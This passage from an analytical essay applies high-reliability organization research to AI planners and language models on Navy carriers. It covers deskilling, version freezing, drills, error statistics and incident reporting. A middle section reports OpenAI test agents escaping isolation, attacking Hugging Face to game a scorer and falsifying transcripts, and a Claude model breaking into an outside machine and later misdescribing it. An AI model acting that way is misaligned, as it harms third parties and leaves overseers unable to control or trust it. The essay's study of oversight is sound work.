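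*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses a third study, which followed doctors at one centre for three years. Their detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the software. The editorial links the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, but the Polish study included no inexperienced doctors.

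Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on AI may therefore reduce people's attention temporarily without destroying the skill. This would be little help on a carrier if the model failed during flight operations, because the crew would have to take over at once.

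The tasks in these studies are closer to spotting aircraft on video or reading their side numbers than to planning where to park them. The studies don't show how fast a handler's crew would get worse at tracking aircraft by eye. The Navy may be able to collect better evidence from its pilots. It could compare pilots who landed on a carrier as students with recent pilots who did not, using landings made with Precision Landing Mode switched off.

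### Teaching people about AI's mistakes

Courses about AI seem an obvious way to improve how sailors rely on it, but experiments give them only modest support.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to build on users' mistakes instead of correcting them, so people who started with a poor ranking got poorer advice. Training people to prompt the assistant reduced this copying and improved its advice, but their mistakes still spread into its answers. These results are preliminary. A handler who mentions a flawed plan to an AI assistant may get the same flaw back in its advice and take this as confirmation.

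Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half got a language model's normal suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians who saw the errors reasoned less accurately, which shows that they were still vulnerable after the course. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the course helped.

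Experience of a model's mistakes seems to help people adjust their reliance on it under some conditions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to how helpful a model was, but not by enough. When they were unsure of their own answer, a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded them 61 percent of the time. Reliance fell to 21 percent, no different from chance, only when participants were very confident in their own answer and received feedback that the model was unhelpful.

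This suggests that sailors need practice in the job itself as much as lessons about AI. A sailor who can place aircraft well without the planner has his own answer to defend. This also complicates using AI to shorten training, because a sailor who has learned the job only with the planner may never gain the confidence to disagree with it.

### The Navy's training plans

The plans officials described at naval conferences in early 2026 were mostly about using AI in training and educating future leaders. In his *Fighting Instructions*, Admiral Caudle tells the service to integrate AI into its readiness and training pipelines, FedTech reported. In February 2026 the Navy had not yet fully integrated AI into the fleet's training cycles or certification assessments.

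Taylor reports that Vice Admiral Vernazza, who leads Naval Information Forces, announced that the command would start a master's programme in applied AI with the Naval Postgraduate School in June. Graduates could be useful on ships if the Navy sent them there, because somebody aboard has to test new versions of the AI component and explain the results to the crew. The programme is for future leaders, so flight deck sailors would still need their own training to recognise a bad parking plan.

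AI may also become an instructor. Clark, Mueller and Posis (2026) reviewed published research on AI tutors for the first phase of flight training in their student thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Evaluating the Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Naval Flight Education*. They concluded that such tutors could make learning more efficient, but first need considerably more development and validation. A mistake in a shared AI tutor could reach every student in the programme, rather than one class at a time as a human instructor's would.

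### Freezing a version for a deployment

The simplest way to give a crew a stable model to learn is to install one version before the workup and keep it until the ship comes home. Sailors could then learn how it behaves before the deck got busy, and replacements who joined mid-deployment could learn from people who had used the same version. The model would have to run on the ship's own hardware, as the Navy already plans.

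By the end of a deployment, the model would be most of a year old and might be well behind what an enemy was using. Freezing it would also leave known faults in place, such as the one in the Gettysburg's IFF system, and would conflict with the July strategy's emphasis on speed.

Freezing the model makes more sense for parking aircraft than for recognizing new missiles, since the deck doesn't change in response to the model. The crew would still need a way to correct serious mistakes, but it could often do so by changing the ordinary software around the model. If the planner keeps sending jets to a broken elevator, for example, a fixed rule could reject any plan that uses that elevator. Sailors can understand a rule like this and check it in a few minutes.

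Freezing also creates differences between ships. A chief who transfers may find a version he has never used, and the crew should tell him so when he arrives. Carriers have long had a similar problem with other equipment. Rochlin and colleagues noted that the Navy can rarely upgrade every ship at once, so each one is at a different stage.

The Navy could make updates less disruptive for models it trains itself, such as the one that tracks aircraft for PATRIOT. Bansal and colleagues trained models with an added penalty for new mistakes on cases that the old version got right. Developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, although very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. The Navy would have less control over a commercial language model, but it could ask suppliers to report compatibility scores on the Navy's own test questions.

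### Drills with the model off, or wrong

Switching the model off now and then would give sailors practice without it, but the Polish study suggests that this may not be enough. After they began using AI, the doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without it, and yet their results in those examinations fell. If the fall reflected a loss of skill or attention, working without AI part of the time did not prevent it.

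A useful drill would therefore measure performance. The crew could track the deck by eye for an hour while PATRIOT ran out of their sight, then compare their board with the aircraft's real positions. A single drill would provide little evidence of whether skill is declining. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 95 to 90 percent of aircraft correctly placed, the crew would need about 435 placements from each of the two periods being compared, or eleven drills per period with forty aircraft on deck. The number would probably be higher, because mistakes within one drill tend to be related.

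Instructors could also show sailors a deliberately wrong plan and see who objects. The evidence on feedback suggests doing this after sailors have learned to plan a deck themselves, and telling them immediately what they missed. Real mistakes from the saved collection would be better material than invented ones, because instructors tend to plant errors they already know how to spot.

Planting errors in drills has risks. If one drill plan in five is wrong but only one real plan in 500 is, sailors may learn to reject good advice or stop taking the drills seriously. A false plan that got into live operations could cause an accident. Drills should run on a separate display while no aircraft are moving, and the crew should know that some of the plans are false but not which ones.

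### A workup for the model

A new version could go through stages, as the crew does. It would start with saved problems from earlier deployments, then plan a quiet deck while the crew made its own plan, and move on to a crowded deck only after doing well on the quiet one. Each update would restart the process.

If the ship saved 200 deck problems and ran each one 20 times, the model would produce 4,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that would take only about eleven hours. The repetition matters because a single run can miss real changes. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* cites measurements in which testing each question only once missed 42 percent of the questions whose results had reliably changed.

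People would need much longer to learn the new pattern of errors, so the ship should give them more than a notice that the software has changed. The test could produce a list of every problem the old version solved and the new one doesn't. A chief could go through that list with each watch and use the worst cases in the next drill.

Steps like these are easy to cut when a ship is behind schedule, as the Navy cut the two weeks of workup in the 1980s. The Navy could reduce the temptation to cut them by making the old version the default. If the new version had not finished its stages when the ship sailed, the crew would keep using the old one, and nobody would have to argue that the ship wasn't ready.

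## Preoccupation with failure when errors look like normal output

Preoccupation with failure is meant to find the mistakes that drills don't cover because nobody has recorded them. Dietterich explains that high-reliability organizations expect their systems to fail in ways nobody has seen yet, and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.

On a carrier the practice works as a cycle. A sailor notices something out of place and reports it, someone finds the cause, the Navy changes the procedure, and the lesson spreads to other ships. A general-purpose model makes each step harder, although the records it leaves can make some of them easier.

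### From a loose bolt to a rule in the manual

The debris walk is the simplest case. Sailors form a line across the flight deck and walk its length, looking for bolts, wire and anything else that a jet engine could suck in. Hamilton (2015), in *Eyes on the Deck*, describes walks at seven in the morning and seven in the evening on the carrier George Washington, with an announcement inviting everyone aboard to join. Beavers (2025), in *USS Theodore Roosevelt FOD (foreign object debris) Walkdown*, photographed sailors on another carrier doing the same. Finding a bolt before it hurts anybody can also send mechanics to look for the aircraft that lost it.

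Landing signal officers grade safe approaches as well as bad ones, so a pilot whose landings are getting worse hears about it before there is an accident. Squadrons can also file hazard reports on dangers that have not yet caused a mishap, and the most important lessons go into the NATOPS manuals, the "book of historical errors". Rochlin and colleagues point out that the rules in these manuals give little guidance on what works best. One senior chief told them about the written procedures, "You have to know it, but it rarely helps when you really need it."

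The cycle had a gap even in 1987. Crews kept no record of a wrong arresting gear setting if someone corrected it in time, so only the people who happened to be listening learned from one of the most common kinds of near miss on the ship.

### Noticing an error that fits the pattern

A bolt stands out on a flight deck because the deck should be bare, and sailors who know the routine notice a wrong call on the landing circuits. But a maintenance summary that leaves out a cracked fitting has the same headings, length and tone as a complete one, so a chief has no reason to check it further.

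A crew could borrow the method of the debris walk and check some outputs at fixed times, whether or not anyone suspects an error. Suppose a model writes 200 maintenance summaries a day and one in 100 omits something serious. If sailors compare ten random summaries a day with the original logs, they have about a 10 percent chance each day of finding a bad one. On average, they will take about ten days to find the first, and by then the model will have written about 20. Checking summaries is also much harder than walking the deck, because anyone can recognize a loose bolt but only someone who understands the equipment can tell whether an omission matters.

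Dietterich suggests that AI systems should themselves watch for anomalies and near misses. Software can do some of this, for example by flagging a summary that never mentions an aircraft with an open fault, but it can also raise false alarms. Dietterich cites the South Wales police, who used face recognition at 15 public events and got 2,451 false alarms and 234 correct matches. He thought a police force could cope by having people check every alarm, but an officer facing an armed suspect could not. Similarly, a maintenance officer could check flagged summaries overnight, but nobody could do so while an aircraft was on final approach.

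### How much a clean record proves

If sailors find no errors, they will want to know how much that tells them. Suppose a model is wrong with probability p each time it is used, and the uses are independent. The chance of n uses in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n estimate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the formula is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Rochlin and colleagues give 30,000 to 40,000 arresting gear settings for a typical deployment, so we can express the formula in terms of time at sea for a hypothetical model that chose the settings.

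| Error rate to rule out | Clean uses needed | Time for one carrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 to 5 days of heavy flying |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About one deployment |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7.5 to 10 deployments |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 75 to 100 deployments |

If the model made one mistake, the last requirement would rise from 3 million uses to about 4.7 million. If the model identified the aircraft once and all four engines were set from that answer, each landing would count as one use instead of four, and the 75 to 100 deployments would become 300 to 375.

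The whole fleet could pool its records. The chiefs estimated six or seven serious errors in twenty years, or one per million settings, which implies that the fleet made roughly 325,000 settings a year. At that pace, three million settings would take about nine years.

A new version of the model may restart the count of error-free uses. With an update every three months, the fleet would collect only about 81,000 uses of each version, enough to rule out an error rate above one in 27,000. Freezing a version for a deployment gives a single carrier limited help, because one error-free deployment rules out only rates above about one in 12,000.

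Engineers need not restart the count from zero if they can show that the two versions behave alike. If the new version gave the same answers as the old one on 300,000 varied cases, its error rate could be at most about one in 100,000 higher. But successive language models have so far differed much more than that, each getting wrong some questions that the one before got right.

Nobody required such a test of the arresting gear before using it, because engineers could argue from its design that it was safe. They knew how an arresting engine turns a weight into a braking force and what could go wrong in the process, so they needed the accident record only to confirm their argument. They have no such argument for an opaque component, so they must rely much more on its record.

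The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed a mistake. If sailors notice only a share d of the model's errors, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). If they notice one error in five, 30,000 uses with no noticed errors rule out only error rates above one in 2,000, not one in 10,000. Arresting gear errors with serious consequences are obvious, so d is close to 1. For maintenance summaries, d might be very low, and nobody can know how low without checking a sample against the logs.

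A model with an error rate of one in 10,000 could meet the one-in-a-million target if an independent check caught 99 of every 100 of its errors. A crew could demonstrate the model's error rate in about one deployment. They would also have to show that the check was that good, perhaps by planting errors in drills.

Engineers can also test a model ashore on millions of cases, which is impossible with a crew. At ten seconds per answer, three million cases would take 347 days on one machine, or three and a half days on a hundred. A computer could check the arresting gear settings, because a table gives the right one for each aircraft type and weight. Parking plans have no such table, and the test cases would come from problems that somebody has recorded or imagined. Three million variations on last year's decks would be weak evidence of how the model would handle a deck with damage nobody has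 seen before.

### Reporting a near miss

A sailor who gets a bad answer from a language model can retype the request, get a good answer and carry on without thinking of it as an incident. If every sailor does this, hundreds of near misses on the ship go unreported.

Software could record corrections without anyone filling in a form, by saving every answer that a sailor rejects, edits or asks for again, with the time and the model version. Someone would need to sort these entries, because some of the original answers would have been right. The record would also leave out the most dangerous cases, in which the sailor accepted a wrong answer, so a short list of corrections could mean either that the model is good or that the crew has stopped checking.

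In November 2023, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was developing a repository of AI incidents and failures for its Responsible AI toolkit, but staff could not use it yet. In June 2026, the law firm Wiley wrote that no federal program comprehensively monitored AI incidents. Its alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), describes a House subcommittee's proposal for a program covering the whole department. Service members, civilian staff and contractors would be able to report any event in which an AI system caused unintended harm or foreseeably could have, operated outside its approved limits, or seriously declined in performance.

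Like the flight deck's halt rule, the plan promises not to punish people for reports made in good faith, and it requires the department to pass on what it learns. Wiley, a law firm, notes that contractors have less protection, since the plan covers only adverse action taken "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley also considers the definitions very broad. Read literally, they could cover a parking plan that a handler corrected before any jet moved, because it could foreseeably have caused harm. Reporting every such plan would overwhelm the office that reads the reports, but a ship that reported none would learn as little as the crews who corrected arresting gear settings and wrote nothing down.

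The House passed a defence bill containing the program on 22 July 2026, by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not yet begun to debate its own version, so the program was still a proposal.

Another proposal, from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would have the Pentagon set reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue is material. They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt.

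This would give the Navy information that no crew could gather by itself. But seven days is a long time on a busy deck, where a crew can make several thousand arresting gear settings in a week. The reports would also go to the Pentagon's leadership. Unless somebody there passed them on quickly, the ships would be in the same position as the Gettysburg's new watch, who didn't know about a fault that others had already noticed.

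### Looking for the cause

On the Truman, investigators traced the broken arresting gear to a missing washer, which sailors can replace and inspectors can look for on other ships. The cause of a model's mistake may be much harder to find and may not be a replaceable part.

The fault might not appear when a technician looks for it. Suppose a planner overlooks a jet's unfolded wings in 3 percent of its answers to one request. If a technician repeats the request 20 times, there is a 54 percent chance that every answer will be correct, and the technician may conclude that the sailor made a mistake. Repeating it about 100 times would give a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, but only if the ship saved the exact request, all the text given to the model with it, and the version of the model that answered it.

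With those records, the technician can change one thing at a time. If the planner stops making the mistake when the note about the wings comes first in the list instead of last, the crew has found a condition under which it fails. The crew can write a rule about the order without an explanation of why it matters, and many NATOPS rules need no deeper explanation either.

The most thorough public investigation of why AI agents misbehaved shows how much such records can explain. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a security test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine what the agents did and why. They spent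 six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The investigators had more evidence than any board that investigates a mishap at sea. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. From these they reconstructed the order of events and inferred a motive. Many agents had tasks with no legitimate solution and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. The transcripts also showed that the agents mistakenly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and this belief shaped much of their behaviour. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never set up such a check. A sailor questioned weeks after an accident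 could hardly give such a detailed account of what he had believed at each moment.

But Wijk and colleagues could not establish where the behaviour came from. One researcher at OpenAI mentioned that the company had trained agents to work together in some cases, which might explain part of it. The agreed scope, however, excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They had a good account of what the agents did and a plausible one of their immediate reasons, but an engineer could not use these to work out what to change in the model.

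The records had flaws too. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although all the cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. There was far too much text for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These agents made errors that went uncaught for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

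A ship's investigators would usually have much less to review, such as one bad plan and the request behind it, and could read it all themselves. But if the model ran on the supplier's computers, they would depend on the supplier for records, as the investigators in the OpenAI case did. OpenAI chose which transcripts to hand over and had the right to remove confidential material from the published report. The investigators said that they noticed no redaction in the transcripts and that OpenAI gave them more data each time they pointed out gaps. If the model ran on the ship's own hardware, the Navy would hold the logs from the start.

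A model's own account of what it did is weak evidence. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organization's computer during a security test, after a configuration mistake gave it access to the internet. When Anthropic questioned the model later, 79 percent of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise and 21 percent as a real machine that was still part of the exercise, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. None of the answers identified it as an unrelated party's machine, though about 1 percent of the model's reasoning during the test had raised that possibility.

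### Searching old records

Stored records also let people search for a failure after learning that it is possible, which a ship cannot do with its crew's memories. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test sessions and found three cases in which its own models had got into other companies' systems.

Yet the search missed the January case. Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the company had overlooked one set of sessions and found the case only in August, about seven months later. Anthropic had the records all along but had not looked in the right place, and the same could happen on a ship that keeps good logs but has no time to read them.

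### Changing the procedure

A week before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had a warning that resembles a near miss. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic overloaded an internal software store, and OpenAI's investigation found that agents had gained administrator rights there. The company paused some of its tests, worked on closing the weakness and switched to a fresh copy of the software. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again by a different route.

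Somebody had noticed the deviation, reported it and dealt with a cause in the software store, but the agents still tended to look for such routes. Installing the fresh copy also erased the earlier messages, and with them some of the evidence of that tendency. The equivalent on a ship would be correcting a bad parking plan and clearing the planner's history so that the crew could start again.

When nobody can repair the model, the crew can still change the software around it, as with the fixed rule for a broken elevator. NATOPS manuals take a similar approach, mostly prohibiting the situations in which pilots' errors kill people rather than removing pilots' tendency to make them.

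A rule about one model version's habits may be useless for the next version. SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the behaviours it described "have changed considerably" as its training evolved across model generations.

Lessons about the task last longer. The Claude model broke into the outside machine after it had accidentally made its own task impossible and had tried eight times to abandon it. Many of OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks. In both cases, models that could neither finish nor abandon their work looked for ways around the rules. This suggests that a flight-deck planner should always be able to report that no plan works, for example when the handler asks it to fit in more aircraft than the deck can hold. Security tests are very different from parking jets, so the Navy would have to test whether the lesson applies to flight decks.

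### Spreading the lesson

Sea stories spread only as fast as the people who tell them move around. The formal channel is the Navy Lessons Learned Program, which collects lessons from operations and exercises. The Navy Warfare Development Center (2023), which manages the program, reported in November 2023 that the Navy was finishing a rewrite of the program's rules and that a major update to the database shared with the other services was on the agenda.

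Language models are now entering this channel. Participants at workshops in Norfolk, Virginia, in April 2026 discussed using them to capture, analyse and apply lessons faster (Delossantos, 2026, *Navy Warfare Development Center Hosts 9th Annual Doctrine and Lessons Learned Workshops*). In 2024, the Marine Corps was already developing a language model system for its decades of after-action reports (DefenseScoop, 2024).

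No sailor can read decades of reports, and a keyword search can miss the connection between two reports that describe the same fault in different words. A language model could group such reports, so a chief on one ship might learn that somebody on another ship had reported the same strange noise in an arresting engine years before.

Summaries are riskier than searches because preoccupation with failure depends on the single odd report, and a summary of 5,000 reports is likely to favour what many of them share. The Hugging Face investigation is the closest thing to a trial of this use. Its analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which often failed to highlight the most important findings, but the investigators thought they could not have done the work in the time available without the agents. A lessons system that returned the original reports and left people to judge which ones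 mattered would keep much of the speed and make omissions easier to find.

Tools that rank work can also make errors that look like normal output. *Navy Lieutenant Recognized for Innovative AI Maintenance Tool 'LOOKOUT AI'* (Mercer, 2026) describes a language model tool that scores and ranks the jobs on a ship's maintenance list by priority. If it ranks an important job too low, the job waits, as many jobs on a busy ship do. A maintenance officer could look for such mistakes by having a chief inspect a few randomly chosen low-ranked jobs each week.

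METR's outside inquiry into the Anthropic incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of release, so a ship could be using a newer version before investigators finish explaining what went wrong with the old one.

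## Whether an organization can be reliable with a part it does not understand

A ship's crew can log a model's mistakes, find some of the conditions that cause them and write rules to address them without anyone aboard understanding the model. Safety researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how much an organization must understand to do dangerous work reliably. They were mostly thinking of reactors, missiles and jets, but their arguments also apply to a language model on a warship.

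### "Almost everything technical"

In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte, who helped start the carrier studies, and Paula Consolini wrote that people in the most reliable organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". These organizations' drive for predictability had led to "relatively stable technical processes". Their members also feared that they had overlooked something.

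If reliability depends on this knowledge, the case against an opaque component has three premises:

1. The safety practices worked in organizations whose people knew nearly everything technical about their work.
2. The researchers never saw the practices at work without that knowledge.
3. No crew has that knowledge of a general-purpose model.

So the carriers' record gives no reason to expect the practices to work with an opaque model, but it doesn't show that they will fail either. La Porte and Consolini were describing organizations they had seen, and a feature that all of them shared could be essential to their reliability, helpful or irrelevant.

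The passage also seems to conflict with the 1987 article, in which La Porte and his co-authors concluded that nobody could know every task needed to fly aircraft from the ship. Both statements can be true if no one understood the whole ship but, for each machine, somebody within reach knew how it failed. A general-purpose model doesn't meet even this weaker condition.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that if an organization really has nearly complete technical knowledge, ordinary safety engineering can reduce its risks fairly easily. The hard cases, which include most high-risk systems, are those where nobody has that knowledge. Read strictly, the condition of nearly complete knowledge limits the high-reliability researchers' findings to a few unusually well-understood organizations. The findings might extend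 further if the condition is read more loosely, but nobody has established how far.

An opaque part could meet a still weaker condition. The crew might not know when or why a model goes wrong, but they would know what a wrong answer could lead to and have a way to stop it.

### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow's claim that accidents are unavoidable in some systems rests partly on a dilemma about authority, summarized in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents. In a tightly coupled system, a small mishap spreads quickly, so somebody at the centre has to be in charge. In a complex system, only people close to the problem understand it well enough to decide. An organization whose system is both tightly coupled and complex needs both central and local control, so it will sometimes have the wrong one in place when trouble starts.

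The high-reliability researchers' main reply to Perrow was that carriers use both centralized and decentralized control, because authority moves to whoever knows most when the tempo rises. But that works only if somebody close to the problem understands it. When the problem lies in a language model, the captain doesn't understand it and usually neither does the sailor using it, so shifting the decision from one to the other gains little. An opaque part therefore weakens the researchers' reply.

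A model can also create the unexpected connections that Perrow worried about. If one uses maintenance notes to plan aircraft parking, a typo in a hydraulics report could cause it to assign a jet to the wrong side of the deck. Neither the mechanic nor the handler would have a reason to expect that.

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested both schools against near misses with American nuclear weapons and added politics to Perrow's argument. Sagan argued that safety is only one of the goals people in an organization pursue, that they have reasons to hide embarrassing errors, and that secrecy keeps others from learning about those errors. A commercial model on a warship would be subject to both the Navy's secrecy and the supplier's.

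The safety record can't settle the dispute because, as Leveson and colleagues point out, readers could take Sagan's near misses as evidence of either luck or strong defences. They also show that Perrow's categories predict accidents badly. He rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He rated manufacturing low on both, though many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they had accidents.

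They are just as critical of the carrier research. An aircraft on final approach leaves no time to confer, but the ship can usually delay or divert aircraft earlier, especially in peacetime, when the researchers went aboard. That slack makes flight operations much less tightly coupled than either school supposed. In wartime, commanders ashore want speed, which reduces the slack. The Truman's accidents in the Red Sea happened during such a deployment.

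### Rochlin's warning about computers

Gene Rochlin, another founder of the carrier studies, spent part of the following decade studying how computers affect skilled work. His *Trapped in the Net* (1997) has a chapter on expert operators and critical tasks. Publishers Weekly's review of the book gives two of his examples. Pilots in cockpits full of screens had too much data to interpret, and nuclear plant operators were less likely to sense intuitively when something was going wrong on the plant floor.

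The bookseller's description on Schweitzer Online mentions two further concerns that apply almost unchanged to language models. Organizations come to depend on the manufacturers of their hardware and software, and they install systems whose workings are so deep in the components that no one fully understands them.

Salon's *Little crashes lead to big crashes* (1997) describes what Rochlin called "slack consumption", a feedback process in which computers and networks keep speeding up the demands on people. He conceded that it hardly matters for email, but he worried about an air traffic control centre in a thunderstorm or a warship in a firefight.

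This is a more specific threat to a flight deck than a general loss of skill. Suppose a planner cuts the time needed to make a parking plan from 30 minutes to one. The handler could spend the other 29 minutes looking for mistakes, or the air wing could launch sooner. If it launches sooner every time, the ship loses the time in which somebody could have caught a bad plan, even if nobody misuses the planner.

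Rochlin's claim about lost expertise needs more caution because the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skills decline. Slack is easier to measure. The Navy could record how long each plan stays on display before the first aircraft moves.

### Dietterich's rule and autonomous weapons

Dietterich starts from the premise that powerful technology magnifies human and design errors. Because every AI system works inside a human organization, the people and the AI together must form a high-reliability organization wherever a mistake could be catastrophic. He concludes that nobody should deploy the AI if the surrounding organization can't achieve that.

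He also wants the AI to monitor the team for overconfidence, reduced attention and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations when it finds them. On a flight deck, even the most junior sailor already has that power. But if the software often mistook concentration for complacency, the crew would soon get annoyed and switch it off.

His rule that people must be able to understand an AI system's structure and predict its behaviour is sensible. But it is hard to apply because it brings back the knowledge condition and, read literally, would keep today's language models out of every high-risk job.

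It is also hard to know which organizations are highly reliable. Researchers have identified them by their long records of safety, and a ship with a new AI model has no such record. The Navy could judge the ship by its practices instead, but inspectors would have to watch people work, not just check manuals and ranks. The Truman's strike group had the right manuals and ranks while its maintenance was failing.

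Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has applied similar reasoning to weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he examined the potential for catastrophic accidents with future weapons that would choose their own targets. In his book *Army of None* (2018), according to Dietterich, he reported that the Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Scharre suggested that only a high-reliability organization could use autonomous weapons safely.

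Yet Scharre has also written that the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 illustrate how normal accidents can occur in military systems. The two positions are consistent if high reliability is necessary for safe use but doesn't guarantee it. The Aegis example has become weaker evidence since he wrote, because the Gettysburg is also an Aegis cruiser.

Even a perfect Aegis record would be limited evidence about fully autonomous weapons, because Aegis crews can identify contacts by hand and hold fire. If a weapon picks its own target after launch, the crew can be careful only beforehand, when it tests the weapon, sets its limits and decides whether to use it. The crew may not be able to correct a problem it notices once the weapon is in flight.

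### Safety in the design of the whole

Leveson and colleagues think both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Their example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, as engineers would expect. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The lander crashed although every part had worked as specified.

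A safe system can contain unreliable parts if its designers make sure that a failure in one of them cannot create a hazard. The fixed rule against sending jets to a broken elevator is one such safeguard. This kind of design is the best argument that an organization can be reliable with a part it does not understand.

Leveson's own method, STAMP, treats accidents as failures to enforce such constraints. It also requires every person or program that controls something to have an accurate picture of its current state. Accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. If PATRIOT, the Navy's camera system for tracking aircraft, supplied the handler's picture of the deck, its designers would need to ask what feedback would let the handler notice that the picture was wrong.

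The approach requires designers to first list the hazards and the ways a part could contribute to them. They could do this for a planner that can only assign aircraft to marked spots, but not for a general-purpose model that any sailor may ask about anything, because its possible uses are endless. Leveson and colleagues also expect manufacturers to tell customers what operating conditions they assumed in their safety analysis, and a company that trains a model for the general public probably didn't assume it would be used on a flight deck.

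Their example of an organization that did put safety first, the Navy's SUBSAFE program, is deliberately narrow. It covers only the watertightness of submarine hulls and the systems needed to recover from flooding. In the 45 years before their article, no submarine in the program was lost through a failure of hull integrity. Flooding never helps a submarine's mission, so safety has little to compete with, whereas on a carrier it often conflicts with speed.

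In a simulation of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, trying to speed up development made the design much less safe. It improved the schedule by less than 2 percent because engineers had to redo so much work. Emphasizing safety early improved both the schedule and the budget. A simulated space program is weak evidence about software updates, but it is a reason to doubt that the Navy's preference for speed will always save time.

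### Decisions made years before the accident

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that both schools begin their analysis too late, because they examine how crews used a system once they had it. One study of military aviation mishaps found that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions while developing the concept. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write the requirements, then design, build and test in order. Sailors and soldiers comment near the end, when changes are expensive.

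| Case | Outcome | What Ding blames in the development |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser Vincennes, 1988 | Crew shot down an airliner, killing 290 people | No display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending |
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen | Known faults in identifying friends, and late testing of what operators could handle |
| Destroyer John S. McCain, 2017 | Collision with a tanker killed ten sailors | Touch-screen steering designed without the Navy's own experts on human factors |
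| Kabul airlift, 2021 | More than 120,000 people flown out safely | Planning software that developers kept revising with its users |

The Vincennes is his most detailed case. The Aegis system's altitude readings correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. To see the trend, they had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would do this for them. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official investigation report does not mention RCA.

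A different explanation is that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number, the label that identifies a contact, and gave the old number to a Navy aircraft that was landing. When the crew asked about the old number, they may have received the wrong aircraft's data. Perrow could call this a normal accident, since two harmless events combined in a way nobody expected. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the risk and made the system warn operators about the change.

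The McCain also illustrates a danger in trusting crews to work around bad equipment. Its captain often ran the steering system in backup mode, which removed safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. Leveson and colleagues argue more generally that front-line workers may lack the knowledge to judge which procedures they can safely ignore, and that this often becomes clear only afterwards.

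Ding argues convincingly that developers belong in the explanation, but his claim that development explains accidents better than the other two theories is less secure. He acknowledges that all three kinds of cause appear in many of the accidents, and all four of his cases are American. The one success also differs from the accidents in more than its software process. The Kabul software scheduled flights, so a failure might have left an aircraft without a tanker, but it couldn't fire a missile.

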